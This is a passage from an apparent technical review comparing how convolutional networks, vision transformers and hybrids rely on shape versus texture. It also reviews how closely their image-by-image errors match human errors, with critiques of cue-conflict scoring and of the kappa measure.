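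OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14, also a transformer, scores 60% in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. That is 27 points below ViT-22B, a larger gap than any Vishniakov and colleagues found between a CNN and a ViT. ViT-22B has about 35 times as many weights, which is the obvious explanation, but the two models differ in almost everything else too. ViT-H-14 was trained on two billion images with captions, while ViT-22B was trained on four billion with labels. ViT-H-14 was also not fine-tuned on ImageNet, and it processes images 224 pixels wide.

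The models also produce their answers differently. ViT-22B uses a classifier for ImageNet's categories, whereas ViT-H-14 compared each image with written descriptions of the 16 test categories and chose the closest. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time between the two models, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the 27-point difference. Blurring the test images raised the unchanged ViT-H-14's score to 96%, so a large gain does not require a larger model.

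### Hybrids

Researchers can use hybrids to test whether wide attention is the feature that matters. Kim and colleagues compared plain ViTs with Swin, whose attention is windowed, and CMT, whose attention covers the whole image. All the networks were trained with labels on the standard ImageNet. In the Base size, the ViT scored 33.9%, CMT 33.1% and Swin 24.4%. In the Small size, CMT scored 31.9%, the ViT 27.3% and Swin 20.7%.

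Swin's low scores, not far from ResNet-50's 19.4%, would fit the idea that restricting attention to windows encourages the use of texture. CMT's scores suggest that adding convolution does not have this effect as long as some attention stays global. But Swin scored higher in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, at 36.4% for the Base version and 40.2% for the Large version. The twelve-point difference between two Swin networks of the same size is larger than the gap between Swin and the ViT in the newer study, and a difference in pretraining data could explain it.

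Kim and colleagues warn against comparing their transformers directly with their CNNs, because the transformers and hybrids were trained on mixed images (two pictures blended, or part of one pasted into another) as well as cropped ones. Their other results suggest that mixing did not create the transformers' lead. They tested eight ResNet-50s that others had trained with mixed images and updated recipes. With the usual restricted choice, these scored between 18.6% and 21.7%, slightly below the plain ResNet-50's 22.2%. Mixing could still affect a transformer differently.

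Both hybrids were more sensitive to shape than the ViT on a newer test that Kim and colleagues designed. They conclude from this test that building up from local to global features helps with shape, but the cue-conflict scores do not support that conclusion.

### Networks trained without labels

Cue-conflict scores are harder to find for the newest general-purpose encoders, such as DINOv3, which turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use. DINO-type training uses no labels, so the resulting network cannot assign an image to a category. Researchers have to add a method for doing so, and their choice of method may affect the score.

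Shape-bias scores for a ResNet-50 trained with the original DINO method can differ widely. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found this CNN to be the most shape-biased model tested, ahead of several ViTs, both on the original cue-conflict images and on versions with the background texture partly or completely removed. Kim and colleagues obtained ImageNet classifications from a DINO-trained ResNet-50 and measured a shape bias of only 16.4%, lower than that of the same architecture trained with labels.

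*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 ViTs without using category names. The models include DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, a recent image-text model. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features to decide whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. The training images were ordinary photographs, and the test images were the same kind of pictures with the object and background filled with random textures or colours. A classifier that depended on the usual textures should have failed on these pictures.

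Accuracy did not fall for several of the networks. It fell most for those trained to classify ImageNet objects, although DeiT-III, one of that group, held up much better than the rest. Larger networks did better than smaller ones. All 25 networks were ViTs, so the type of architecture cannot explain these differences. ViTs with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the design alone is not enough for good performance. The study did not include CNNs and measured how well networks separate objects from backgrounds, not how they classify them, so its results cannot be converted into shape-bias scores.

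### Architecture, data and objective side by side

The table lists the main cue-conflict scores and how each network was trained. The figures from Kim and colleagues are based on each network's top choice among all 1,000 categories.

| Network | Type | Training data | Objective | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CNN | ImageNet | labels | 9.9% | Kim and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | labels | 19.4% | Kim and colleagues |
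| Inception-v3 | CNN | ImageNet | labels | 55.8% | Kim and colleagues |
| Swin-Base | hybrid | ImageNet | labels | 24.4% | Kim and colleagues |
| CMT-Base | hybrid | ImageNet | labels | 33.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| ViT-Base | ViT | ImageNet | labels | 33.9% | Kim and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt, 89M weights | CNN | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | labels | 33.3% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ViT, 87M weights | ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | labels | 39.8% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
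| ConvNeXt, 350M weights | CNN | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | labels | 41.3% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ViT, 632M weights | ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | labels | 57.1% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt, 89M weights | CNN | LAION-400M | image-text contrastive | 45.9% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ViT, 87M weights | ViT | LAION-400M | image-text contrastive | 46.4% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
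| ConvNeXt, 350M weights | CNN | LAION-2B | image-text contrastive | 67.0% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ViT, 632M weights | ViT | LAION-2B | image-text contrastive | 58.5% | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | ViT | JFT, about 4 billion images, then ImageNet | labels | 87% | *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* |

Among networks trained on the standard ImageNet, the ViT scores higher than most CNNs but well below Inception-v3. Inception-v3 and VGG-16 are both CNNs, yet their scores differ by 46 points, about three times the largest gap between a ViT and its ConvNeXt counterpart, so knowing that a network is convolutional is evidently not enough to predict its score.

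The matched networks suggest that an architecture's effect depends on the training. Moving from labels to CLIP training raised ConvNeXt's shape score by 12.6 points in the Base size and 25.7 in the largest, but raised the ViT's by 6.6 and 1.4. Matching whole captions may reward texture less than matching labels does, which would remove the CNN's disadvantage but would not explain why the larger CNNs then overtook the ViTs. The training images changed along with the objective, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

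Training can also change the score a great deal, even when the architecture and the photographs stay the same. Kim and colleagues included copies of ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images slightly altered to make it fail. With the usual restricted choice, the copy trained on one of the strongest alterations had a shape bias of 73.8%, compared with 22.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This increase of more than 50 points is much larger than the effect of replacing a ConvNeXt with its ViT counterpart, which changed the score by at most 16 points and sometimes lowered it.

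## Whether the test measures shape, and what newer tests show

Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 73.8%, but when Kim and colleagues tested the network on outlines and surface patterns separately, it recognized both less well than an ordinary ResNet-50 did. When they ran ResNets at progressively lower numerical precision, the networks also became less accurate and worse at recognizing either cue, yet their cue-conflict shape scores rose. A higher shape score therefore need not mean better use of shape. Critics blame both the test's images and its scoring.

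### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Because shape bias is a ratio, a network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% scores 80%, the same as a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. When Kim and colleagues tested CNNs with all of ImageNet's categories to choose from, the CNNs named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%, so their scores depended on about a quarter of the images.

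Scoring usually counts only the test's own categories, which can also change a network's answer. If its top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit is not on the list, the answer counts as "cat". This restriction matters little for most CNNs, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 90.3% with all categories allowed.

The cue-conflict images do not cleanly separate shape from texture. Style transfer copies filter correlations as texture, and these can preserve small pieces of outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* gives the example of a boat with "chair texture" in which parts of chairs are still visible. Kim and colleagues looked for this overlap by comparing which categories networks classified most successfully in different kinds of image. Success with the cue-conflict textures correlated with success on pictures that contained only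 shape. Success with the cue-conflict shapes correlated with success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so these shapes seem to be a poor measure of an object's overall form.

In cue-conflict images, one cue often makes the other hard to see. A keyboard with elephant texture, for example, looks like elephant skin, and the keyboard is hardly visible. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in such images, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed with each other more on shape than on texture, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 versus 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

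People in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they could not make out the texture. If they had named each cue as often as Kim's participants could recognize it, their shape bias would have been 78 / (78 + 42), or 65%, rather than the 95.9% they scored. The 65% is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different procedures, but it suggests that unclear textures explain only part of the human preference for shape. The response screen may explain some of the rest, because its category icons were silhouettes.

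The background is another problem when testing networks. The texture fills the whole picture, whereas the shape appears only once, so a CNN that averages its responses over all positions will pick up more evidence for the texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in 86 networks, using a version of the images from *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* that has no texture outside the object. Shape scores rose substantially across the networks. For ordinary networks, removing the background texture raised the score about as much as training on repainted pictures had, although the networks themselves had not changed.

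### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, which presents one cue at a time. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, including clock and hourglass, have distinctive shapes, and the other ten, including strawberry and cheetah, have distinctive textures. The researchers made each shape image by cutting the object out of a photograph, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They made each texture image by rearranging patches taken from inside the object, away from its edges.

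The comparison of the two tests included 88 people, 66 of whom saw the new images. These 66 named 99% of the new shapes and 87% of the new textures correctly. Their agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, much higher than the 0.29 for cue-conflict textures.

The new score, called sensitivity, gives partial credit when the correct category is near the top of a network's list of answers:

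shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of shape images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct category for image i. Suppose a network ranks the correct category first for one image, second for another and fourth for a third. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58, while its accuracy is 1/3, or 0.33. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula with the texture images. The network's shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

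The table shows results for networks trained with labels on the standard ImageNet.

| Network | Type | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | CNN | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, plain recipe | CNN | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, a mixed-image recipe | CNN | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
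| ViT-Base | ViT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Swin-Base | hybrid | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| CMT-Base | hybrid | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Swin and CMT both score higher for shape than the plain ViT. This advantage did not show up in the older test, and Kim and colleagues credit it to the hybrids' local-to-global design. For Swin, the new result depends more on the scoring than on the images. Its shape preference is still slightly lower than the ViT's, as it was on the cue-conflict images, but it recognizes both shape and texture better, which a ratio cannot show. Both hybrids are also more accurate on ordinary photographs (83.1% for Swin and 84.5% for CMT, against 79.0% for the ViT), so part of their advantage may come from being better networks overall.

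The training recipe made a larger difference than these changes in architecture. The eight ResNet-50s trained with mixed images had shape sensitivities of roughly 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the plain version. The best outscored both Swin-Base and ViT-Base. The transformers had also trained on mixed images, so this comparison is fairer than one with plainly trained CNNs, though the recipes still differed in other ways.

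Among the plainly trained CNNs, shape sensitivity increased with receptive field size (rank correlation 0.94). Texture sensitivity tended to be higher in networks with small receptive fields. The BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares had a shape sensitivity of just 0.05.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. The researchers checked it partly by confirming that training methods they expected to encourage shape did raise shape preference, so confidence in the test depends on those expectations being correct. When they used categories without a distinctive shape or surface, these effects were no longer statistically significant. Because each image contains only one cue, the test cannot show which cue a network would follow when shape and surface cues conflict.

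### Shape, texture and accuracy

Researchers using the cue-conflict test have reached opposite conclusions about whether networks that prefer shape recognize ordinary photographs more accurately. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that preferred texture were more accurate, but among networks with different architectures and similar training, those that preferred shape were.

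Neither pattern shows that the preference itself improves accuracy. Twelve of the 32 ResNet-50s had undergone adversarial training, which raises the cue-conflict shape score but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The mixed-image recipes raised accuracy from 76.1% to as much as 80.3% but slightly lowered the shape score. Together, these two groups could make a preference for texture appear to improve accuracy. In the comparison of architectures, the BagNets were poor at both shape and ordinary recognition, while deeper CNNs with wider receptive fields were better at both. With REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

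A much larger survey, *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023), compared 624 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the relationship between shape bias and accuracy varies with the type of network. The correlation was 0.45 overall, 0.78 within the ResNeXt family of CNNs, and a statistically insignificant 0.22 within the ViTs. The network with the highest shape bias, over 60%, was a CNN, and it was also the most accurate.

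Oliveira and colleagues also estimated how much of each network's second-to-last layer represents shape or texture. They gave the networks pairs of images that shared only their shape or only their texture, and measured how strongly each unit's responses to the two images correlated. They used the average correlations to calculate the shares of "shape neurons" and "texture neurons". Across the 624 networks, those with more shape neurons tended to have fewer texture neurons (a correlation of −0.91).

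The method itself produces some of this apparent competition between the two cues. The shares for shape, texture and everything else must add up to 100%, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. The method also doesn't identify any individual neuron as belonging to shape or texture. The REFINED-BIAS results for Swin and the ViT show that one network can be better than another at recognizing both shape and texture.

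### Removing one cue at a time

Another approach is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy falls. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* did this with 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The researchers disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape. The researchers reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names instead of the silhouette icons.

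The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% |
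| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| DeiT (ViT) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| Swin (hybrid) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while the finer shuffle reduced it by almost three quarters. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and have no inherent bias towards texture. A modern training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the finely shuffled images without changing its architecture. ResNet-50 then performed about as well on them as ConvNeXt and the ViT, while CLIP came closest to people.

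Even so, ResNet-50 depended on texture more than people did. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by only 2%. It is also hard to say how much of the accuracy lost to shuffling is due to disrupted shape, because cutting up a photograph creates false edges between the pieces. Modern training recipes often erase or replace parts of images, which may have prepared networks for this kind of damage.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the two alterations may not be equally severe. A small shuffle and a strong blur cannot be compared directly, and accuracy may fall more simply because one of them destroys more information. They therefore measured how far each alteration blurred the differences between categories, using hand-designed image features instead of a trained network. For each set of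 images they calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage was then

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as distinct as before. The researchers weakened texture with Gaussian blur and distorted shape by bending the image along a grid. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy from the blur than from the bending. This supports the older view that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

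Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with bending, which leaves neighbouring parts connected. In a preliminary test with one fixed setting for each alteration and no matching, blur already hurt four of the five CNNs more than bending did. The new result may therefore be due as much to the choice of alteration as to the matching. Blur also softens an object's outline, so it doesn't test texture alone.

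Transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than CNNs under both alterations. But the transformer group included Swin, a CLIP model and BEiTv2, which had learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of images. In the preliminary test, the ViT trained on ImageNet kept 73.1% of its accuracy under blur, less than EfficientNet's 75.5%, while another transformer, DeiT-III, kept 93.5%. The transformers' average lead is therefore weak evidence about the effect of attention itself.

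### Outlines and the arrangement of parts

A network can recognize the curve of a hammer's claw without registering where the claw sits on the handle. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested these two abilities separately in VGG-19, an older CNN. They rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes that the network could name, keeping most of the local curves intact. The network's top five guesses still included the correct name for five of the six, and included "sweatshirt" for the sixth, a shirt. People who saw the scrambled silhouettes for one second recognized only 23% of them.

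The researchers then kept the overall shapes but gave them jagged edges. People recognized 92% of these silhouettes, whereas VGG-19's top five guesses never included the correct name. Some of its guesses were curly-haired dogs, presumably because the jagged edges resembled fur.

Six silhouettes and one CNN are too few to support a claim about all CNNs, but the contrast with people is striking, and it explains how a network can use shape without processing the object as a whole. Baker and colleagues had no evidence about transformers, whose attention could in principle relate distant parts of an image from the first layer.

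In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both families by asking which of three pictures was the odd one out. One was an ordinary photograph. The other two had the same local patterns in a scrambled arrangement, made by matching filter correlations, as in style transfer. People picked the photograph 85.5% of the time and ResNet-50 69.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which has a high cue-conflict shape score, picked it only 52.6% of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore texture without learning much about arrangement.

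ViTs trained with labels had no clear advantage over CNNs, and ViT-Base did worse than ResNet-50. A ViT trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images scored 93.7%, higher than people. It may have done so partly by detecting traces of the scrambling, since the scrambled pictures differed from the photographs in more than the arrangement of parts.

Visual anagrams avoid this problem because both pictures are artificial. Doshi and colleagues used a diffusion model to create sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. A network gets credit for each of the 72 pairs only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible answers for each picture, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

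The best networks, all ViTs trained with captions or without labels, came close to human performance. They belonged to the SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 families. A SigLIP ViT-Base solved 77.8% of the pairs, while a ViT-Base trained with labels solved 23.6%, although both had about the same accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-50 solved 16.7%. The SigLIP ViT solved 39 more pairs than the label-trained ViT, which solved only five more than ResNet-50. BagNets solved between 1.4% and 5.5%, so patterns at the joins between pieces were evidently not enough to reveal the answer.

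Doshi and colleagues then tested whether the successful networks needed long-range attention. In a DINOv2 network that solved 61.1% of the pairs, they allowed patches in selected layers to draw information only from neighbours one or two steps away. Its score fell sharply when they did this in the middle layers. When they instead blocked only the nearby patches, the score hardly changed. Restricting attention to neighbours had less effect on the label-trained ViT, which already relied less on distant patches.

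This is causal evidence that DINOv2 uses wide attention to recognize the arrangement of parts, but the two restrictions removed very different numbers of patches. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them lie within two steps of any patch, counting the patch itself. Limiting attention to these neighbours therefore removed about 95% of the patches, while blocking them removed about 5%. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of near and distant patches.

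### Which claims about architecture hold up

The cue-conflict test still shows which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture disagree. Jiang and colleagues call this cue preference and distinguish it from reliance, the amount of accuracy a network loses without a cue. A CNN might rely little on texture in ordinary photographs and still call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. The test is therefore still useful for predicting mistakes on objects with misleading surfaces, but its scores do not measure how well a network recognizes shape.

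The best-supported claim is that a network needs to combine information over a wide area to make good use of shape. BagNets did badly on the cue-conflict images, REFINED-BIAS and the anagrams, three tests that present shape in very different ways. The evidence that windowed attention favours texture is much weaker, because Swin scored low on the cue-conflict images but recognised shapes better than the plain ViT.

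The general advantage of ViTs over CNNs has not been consistent either. CNNs and ViTs trained with labels perform similarly on the anagram test, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe matches a ViT on shuffled photographs. Long-range attention does seem to help a ViT recognize how parts fit together, if its training encourages this. It is unclear whether a CNN could learn this equally well, because the caption-trained networks in Doshi and colleagues' comparison were all ViTs.

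## Whether networks and people make mistakes on the same images

A network could match people on every shape test and still fail on pictures that people find easy, so researchers compare answers image by image. In most of these comparisons, people agreed with one another about which images are hard much more than networks agreed with people. CNNs and ViTs usually differed only slightly in how much they agreed with people, and studies differ on which agreed more.

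### Calculating error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to compare CNNs with people. Two observers classify the same images, and each answer counts only as right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images that both observers got right or both got wrong.

Accurate observers will often agree by chance. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their errors independently, they are both right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement is therefore

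c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that chance leaves room for:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person names 80% of the images correctly, a network names 75% correctly, and they are both right or both wrong on 74%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.65, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.26. Most of the 74% agreement comes from both observers being fairly accurate. A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on the same images. A negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

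Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa with a hypothetical case in which one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers the rest independently. If both observers have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied.

### Unequal accuracy and small samples

Two observers with different accuracies cannot agree on every image, because the more accurate one must succeed on some images where the other fails. Their agreement can be at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70, that maximum is 0.75 and the expected agreement is 0.68, so kappa cannot exceed (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. At these accuracies, a network could fail on every image the person got wrong and still score only 0.22. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 regardless of how the other performs.

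Kappa is also imprecise when there are few images. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the images, with repeats allowed, and recalculate kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, on images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. Few of the experiments on CNNs and transformers meet both conditions.

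### CNNs, people and a brain-inspired network

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, with human observers. Ten people saw the cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes, and two saw ordinary photographs. For the cue-conflict images, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the shape.

The CNNs agreed with one another even more than people did on the three kinds of altered image. Networks from the same family agreed slightly more on average, but the highest agreement score, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and connections. The details of a CNN's design therefore had little effect on which images it got wrong.

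Agreement between CNNs and people was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and edge drawings. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 had an average kappa of 0.068 with people, compared with 0.331 between people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies.

However, unequal accuracy explains much of this result. ResNet-50 named the shape in 18% of the cue-conflict images and people named it in about 78%, so kappa could not exceed about 0.12. For the edge drawings, ResNet-50 was right 14% of the time and people 87%, which limits kappa to about 0.05. These low scores mostly reflect the CNNs' failure to recognize the shapes, and are weak evidence about whether the errors would otherwise have matched.

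The other two kinds of image are more informative. On silhouettes, ResNet-50 was right 54% of the time and people about 75%, which would allow a kappa above 0.5. CNNs agreed with people more on these images, and those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more. On ordinary photographs, CNNs and people were both about 96% accurate, yet the gap in agreement remained. This is better evidence that CNNs and people use different strategies, although it comes from just two people and from images that produced few errors.

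Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the brain. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes its four stages, which correspond to the successive visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT in primates. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning a stage can process its own output again, whereas ResNet-50 processes each image in a single pass. CORnet-S led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour.

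CORnet-S did no better than ResNet-50 at matching human errors. Its kappa with people on the cue-conflict images was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 both named the shape in 18% of the images, so accuracy limited their kappa with people equally, and a difference in that limit cannot explain why their scores were so similar. The two networks also agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.711).

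This is good evidence against the idea that adding recurrence to a CNN is enough to produce human-like errors. But people saw each picture only briefly, which limits recurrent processing in the brain, and CORnet-S has no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Recurrence might matter more on other tasks. In *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony* (2024), people and networks followed objects in videos. CV-RNN, a recurrent network that uses synchronized activity to keep track of objects, matched people's errors better than the other networks did, but less well than people matched one another (agreement above 0.5).

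### Four transformers and one ResNet

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* was the first study to compare the errors of ViTs and CNNs with those of people, and its design was fairly well matched. It tested four ViTs (Base and Large models with patches of 16 or 32 pixels) against one ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images. All five networks were trained on ImageNet-21k and the standard ImageNet.

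The researchers wanted to know what kinds of mistakes the networks made, which kappa does not measure. Calling a car a truck is as wrong as calling it a dog, though most people would find the first mistake more understandable. They therefore calculated how each observer's errors were distributed across the image categories. If 30 of a network's 100 errors were on pictures of cats, for instance, cats had a share of 0.30.

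They then measured the difference between two distributions, p and q, with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JS(p, q) = √[ (D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2 ]

Here m is the average of the two distributions, and D(p‖m) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) measures how far p departs from it. The distance is 0 if the errors are distributed identically. The researchers used two versions. The class-wise distance compares which of the 16 categories each observer tends to get wrong. The inter-class distance also considers which wrong answer each observer gave, so it compares 240 kinds of error (16 true categories with 15 possible wrong answers each).

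The ViTs were closer to people on kappa and on the class-wise distance, meaning that they had trouble with more of the same images and categories. They also had a higher shape bias. The ResNet was closer on the inter-class distance, meaning that it confused categories in a more human-like way. The researchers had not expected this, and it is a reason not to describe either family as more human-like overall.

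Part of the ViTs' advantage on kappa may come from their higher shape bias. A network that names more of the shapes in cue-conflict images is closer to people in accuracy, which raises the highest kappa it can reach. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on varying amounts of repainted pictures, kappa with people rose from 0.068 to 0.098 and then 0.195 as shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.7% and then 81.4%. The class-wise distance also favoured the ViTs, and accuracy affects it less because it compares shares of errors instead of their number.

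The ResNet's advantage on the inter-class distance is less certain. With 1,280 images, even an observer who misclassified every image would make only about five errors of each kind on average, so chance strongly affects the distribution.

The researchers then continued training the ResNet and the smallest ViT on ImageNet pictures altered with rotation, blur, noise, colour changes, edge filtering and missing rectangles. Both networks became more shape-biased, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's, and it scored significantly worse on kappa and on the inter-class distance. The ViT's error consistency did not change significantly.

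The extra training may have affected the two networks differently for reasons other than architecture. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.3 for the ViT and 0.03 for the ResNet, with different schedules and training lengths. The ResNet also lost more accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its training settings may have suited it less well.

The difference in size is another problem, because even a ViT-Base has more than three times as many weights as a ResNet-50. The comparison also included only one CNN, so its results could reflect something particular to that network. It tested four ViTs, but establishing a difference between the two families would require several CNNs as well.

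### Fifty-two models on distorted images

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with 52 models and 90 people who completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory. Twelve of the 17 image sets contained photographs with alterations such as noise, blur, rotation or reduced contrast. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and pictures repainted in the style of paintings. Several people saw each image, so the researchers could compare individual errors.

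The 52 models included 24 standard CNNs, eight CNNs trained without labels, five with adversarial training, five ViTs and CLIP, which also used a ViT. The rest were CNNs trained on much larger datasets. The table shows results for ten of the models, averaged over the 17 sets.

| Model | Type | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
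| BiT ResNet-101 | CNN | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | CNN | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | CNN | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | CNN | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ViT-Base | ViT | 1.3 million | 65.8% | 0.223 |
| ViT-Base | ViT | 14 million | 66.9% | 0.209 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-Large | ViT | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
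| Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP came first, but the next models in the table are CNNs. The BiT ResNet-50, a CNN, matched people's errors less well than the four ViTs in the earlier study, but here it scored higher than both ViTs trained on 14 million images. The earlier study used only cue-conflict images, so the ViTs' advantage may be limited to such images.

In some comparisons, training affected kappa more than architecture did. Among the five ResNet-50s in the adversarial group, kappa was 0.178 for the one trained on unaltered images and 0.240 for the one trained on the most strongly altered images, although accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. Replacing a standard ResNet-50 with a ViT-Base trained on the same number of images raised kappa by 0.015.

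Geirhos and colleagues used a linear regression to separate the effects of architecture, dataset size and objective. It explained about half of the variation in kappa among the 52 models. Transformers scored significantly higher than CNNs (p = 0.019), and models trained on more than standard ImageNet scored significantly higher than those that weren't (p = 0.00003). The objective had no significant effect by itself, but its effect depended on dataset size (p = 0.006).

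The evidence for an effect of architecture is weak, because only six of the 52 models were transformers and the regression treated closely related models, such as ResNets of different depths, as independent. The combined effect of training objective and dataset size probably depended on CLIP alone, since the eight models trained without labels all used ImageNet. A similar regression on accuracy showed no overall advantage for transformers, although their advantage varied with dataset size.

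The errors of more accurate models were more human-like on only some image sets. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, people were more accurate than most models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its kappa with people. On the other 12 sets, where many models were more accurate than people, more accurate models did not have higher kappa.

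Much of this pattern could arise because unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. Improving a model that is less accurate than people narrows the gap and raises the maximum possible kappa, while improving one that is already more accurate widens the gap and lowers the maximum. Noisy Student fits this explanation because it was by far the most accurate model but had one of the lower kappas.

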